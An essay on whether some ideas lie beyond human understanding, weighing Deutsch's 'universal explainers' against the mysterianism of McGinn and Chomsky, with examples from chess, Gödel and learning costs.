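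In a story of Edward's, a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The adults explain on the board that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. He can't follow, although he knows every piece and rule they mention. They test him further and find that he can follow simple mates but will never be able to follow one like this. The story suggests that knowing all the words and concepts in an explanation isn't always enough to understand it, and that adults might fail to understand Dennett's book in the same way.

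But the child seems to struggle because he can't keep track of the moves, and paper would help with that. Even if the losing side had thirty possible replies each time, there would be only 27,000 lines to check. He could go through them one at a time and confirm that the mate works without seeing why. Whether he could ever see why depends on whether someone can find an explanation that gives him less to remember.

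### Are people universal explainers?

David Deutsch thinks that only a lack of speed or memory could stop people from understanding something, and that tools can extend both. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers" and compares this ability to a change in how people wrote numbers. Roman numerals need either new symbols or longer and longer rows of M's as numbers get bigger. A fairly small change in the rules, using ten digits whose value depends on their position, removed that limit and let people write any whole number, however large.

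Deutsch thinks something similar happened when people became able to invent explanations and criticise them. If he is right, we can't infer anything about people from the limits of rats, because rats never made this change. He also argues that anyone who says part of the world is beyond explanation is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

Deutsch's claim has two parts, which need different evidence. People can carry out any computation with enough time and paper, but they can follow a program step by step without understanding what it does. So Deutsch must also show that people can invent whatever concepts an explanation requires. Chomsky replies that an infinite range can still have limits. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is in Greek. Deutsch's own example has the same problem. We can write every whole number using the ten digits, but we can't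 write √2 exactly with a finite number of digits, even if we add a decimal point.

Deutsch could reply that when digits weren't enough, people invented the sign √. The disagreement is then about whether people will always be able to invent the next sign they need, and the only direct evidence is how they have done so far. Boudry imagines aliens who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found people with no writing or mathematics and might have reported that most of the universe was beyond human understanding. Human brains have hardly changed since, but people now know about viruses, black holes and the curvature of space.

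That record is impressive but biased. A list of everything people have understood can't include anything they are unable to understand, so it would look impressive whether or not such things exist. It is strong evidence against the view that people can understand only what comes naturally to them, but much weaker evidence against a limit beyond that.

McGinn suggests a possible exception to Deutsch's claim. A man born blind may learn all of optics and still not know what it is like to see red, and nobody knows what it is like to be a bat that finds its way by echoes. These ideas aren't complicated, and more speed or memory wouldn't supply them. Deutsch could say that knowing what red looks like is having an experience rather than understanding an explanation. But even if it does count as an idea, the blind man lacks sight rather than intelligence, so a superintelligence without sight might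 be no better off.

### When tools give answers without understanding

Boudry is optimistic mainly because people don't think with their brains alone. They use telescopes, paper and mathematics, and they work together. No scientist could keep in mind all the processes that make up the climate, so scientists build computer models of it.

These aids help in different ways. Learning algebra extends a person's understanding by letting her think thoughts she couldn't have had before. A climate model may instead give her a forecast she can't explain. Boudry mentions an extreme case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody in the story knows what this means.

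This is the hardest problem for the optimists. If understanding has to fit in one person's head, then notes, colleagues and machines may give people any number of correct answers without understanding, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis did in November 2026. Vlerick and Boudry give less weight to intuitive grasp, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. They still require a coherent set of ideas that fits the facts, and someone with a correct answer from a machine may not have one.

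Optimists can say that groups understand things too. Suppose one climate scientist knows about sea ice and another about clouds. Together they may be able to work out and explain what would happen with half as much ice, even if neither could alone. It seems reasonable to say that the pair understands. If all they can do is run a climate model and read out the result, they don't, and adding more colleagues who can only do the same wouldn't change that.

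### Would people recognise a mind they couldn't translate?

Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, doubted that it makes sense to suppose that some creature has a language full of truths that nobody could translate into ours. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that we can't separate the idea of a true sentence from the idea of translating it. We can explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying that it is true if snow is white, but then we have translated it. And if we couldn't translate any of a creature's noises, it is hard to see why we would call them a language.

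This is a strong argument against a mind that is alien in every way, but such a mind is an unusual case. Visitors from another planet might talk about food and stones in ways we can translate, but also exchange long messages that we can't. If they built a new kind of working machine after each exchange, we would have good evidence that the messages meant something, just as a novice can tell from a prodigy's results that she knows something he doesn't.

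Davidson rejected partial cases too. He thought we could never tell whether such visitors had different concepts from ours or just different beliefs. That might be true, but there could still be a difference even if we couldn't detect it. Nagel's nine-year-olds couldn't translate a textbook on relativity, and might not even be sure it was one, but its contents would still be true.

Edward thinks Nagel's example shows why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, but that Nagel didn't answer Davidson's reasons for doubting that such truths exist. Edward also argues that the two views are compatible. We might be able to translate everything a superior being says into English and still be unable to follow the translation, like the child who couldn't follow the checkmate.

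### Why nobody can give an example

People who believe in closure also face a serious difficulty. Nobody can present an idea and show that no human could grasp it, because anyone who could state the idea clearly enough would already have grasped some of it. McGinn can touch his missing property, as Descartes says we can touch a mountain, but he can describe it only as whatever explains how the brain produces consciousness.

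Boudry adds that to be sure the problem is insoluble, McGinn would need to know what the problem really is, how the human mind works, and why no combination of tools could ever let the mind solve it. Dennett thought even raising such a question could prove a pessimist wrong, because it gives people something to investigate.

A lack of examples doesn't prove that no such ideas exist, though. Nearly all strings of a million coin tosses are complex, in the sense that no program much shorter than the string can produce it. But for any reliable set of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string is that complex. For the usual axioms, that level is almost certainly far below a million digits. So mathematicians know that almost every long string is extremely complex, but they can't prove it of any particular one.

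Mathematicians can prove that complex strings exist by counting the short programs, but nobody has a similar argument for ideas that no human could grasp. People may still be able to understand a truth that never occurs to any of them. Most truths will never occur to anyone, because people will have only a finite number of thoughts and there are infinitely many truths. These include sums with too many digits to write down, and any child who can add understands that kind of sum.

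Chomsky thinks people have already met a real mystery. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity implied that the sun pulls on the earth across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. In Chomsky's account, scientists never came to understand how this could be so, but stopped expecting the world to make sense to them and settled for theories they could understand.

Gravity is a doubtful example, however. Any physics student can explain that it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. And in 1915 Albert Einstein produced a theory in which the sun bends space and time around it, and any change in its pull spreads outwards at the speed of light, so nothing has to act instantly across a gap. Newton's sense of absurdity was a good clue that something was missing. Chomsky's standard for understanding is that the world should work like a machine whose parts push one another, so he might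 say that bent space and time are no easier to conceive of than Newton's pull. But people can understand many things that don't work like such a machine.

### A wall or a rising cost?

Boudry suggests that the limits of knowledge might be more like a bog than a wall. People would make slower and slower progress for the same effort, but they would never reach a point where they had to stop. Both sides often write instead as if people could either understand an idea or never understand it.

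Suppose, for example, that a subject consists of a series of ideas. The first takes an hour to learn, and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before. A person who studies for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years has 80,000 hours. The first sixteen ideas take 65,535 hours, and the seventeenth would take another 65,536, so she never finishes it, even though she could learn any idea in the series if she had enough time.

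A mind that worked a thousand times faster would get only as far as the twenty-sixth idea. If a teacher halved the time needed for every idea, the student would get just one idea further. But if someone found a better way of thinking about the subject, so that each idea took one and a half times as long as the last instead of twice as long, the student could learn twenty-six ideas herself, as many as the faster mind learned the old way. If real subjects are anything like this, new concepts can matter more than speed.

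Logic provides a real example of an enormous cost that a change of viewpoint can remove. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write a mathematical statement that amounts to this:

This statement has no proof from these axioms with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

Suppose the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the statement had a proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, that proof would show that the statement was false, and the axioms would contradict themselves. So the statement is true. It can be proved from the axioms by checking every shorter candidate, but any proof from them needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet anyone willing to assume that the axioms are consistent can see in a few lines why the statement is true.

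New ideas do seem to be getting harder to find in some fields. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But ideas often get easier to understand after they have been discovered. Only a few people in Europe could use calculus in 1690, and now many teenagers can.

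It would be very hard to tell from experience whether an idea was impossible to grasp or just very difficult. Someone who had studied it for twenty years without progress might be one good explanation away from understanding it, or might never understand it. They should give up if the idea is impossible for them to grasp, but if it is only difficult, they should ask whether it is worth the effort.

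McGinn has more recently argued, in *Limits of Intelligence* (2025), that intelligence may not be able to go much further than it has in humans. He compares reality to checkers. Once people know the rules, he thinks, nobody can become enormously better at it than anyone else. He guesses that humanity is about nine-tenths of the way to the highest possible intelligence, though he still believes that human minds have limits of their own. If he is right, people wouldn't look stupid even next to a far older civilisation.

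His own examples count against him, because they show that a person can know the rules of a subject and still be far from knowing what follows from them. He doubts that vastly superior beings would be much better than people at chess, but programs now easily beat the world's best players, even though everyone who plays knows all the rules. Arithmetic, another of his examples, has no final level either, because any reliable set of axioms leaves some arithmetical truths unproved.
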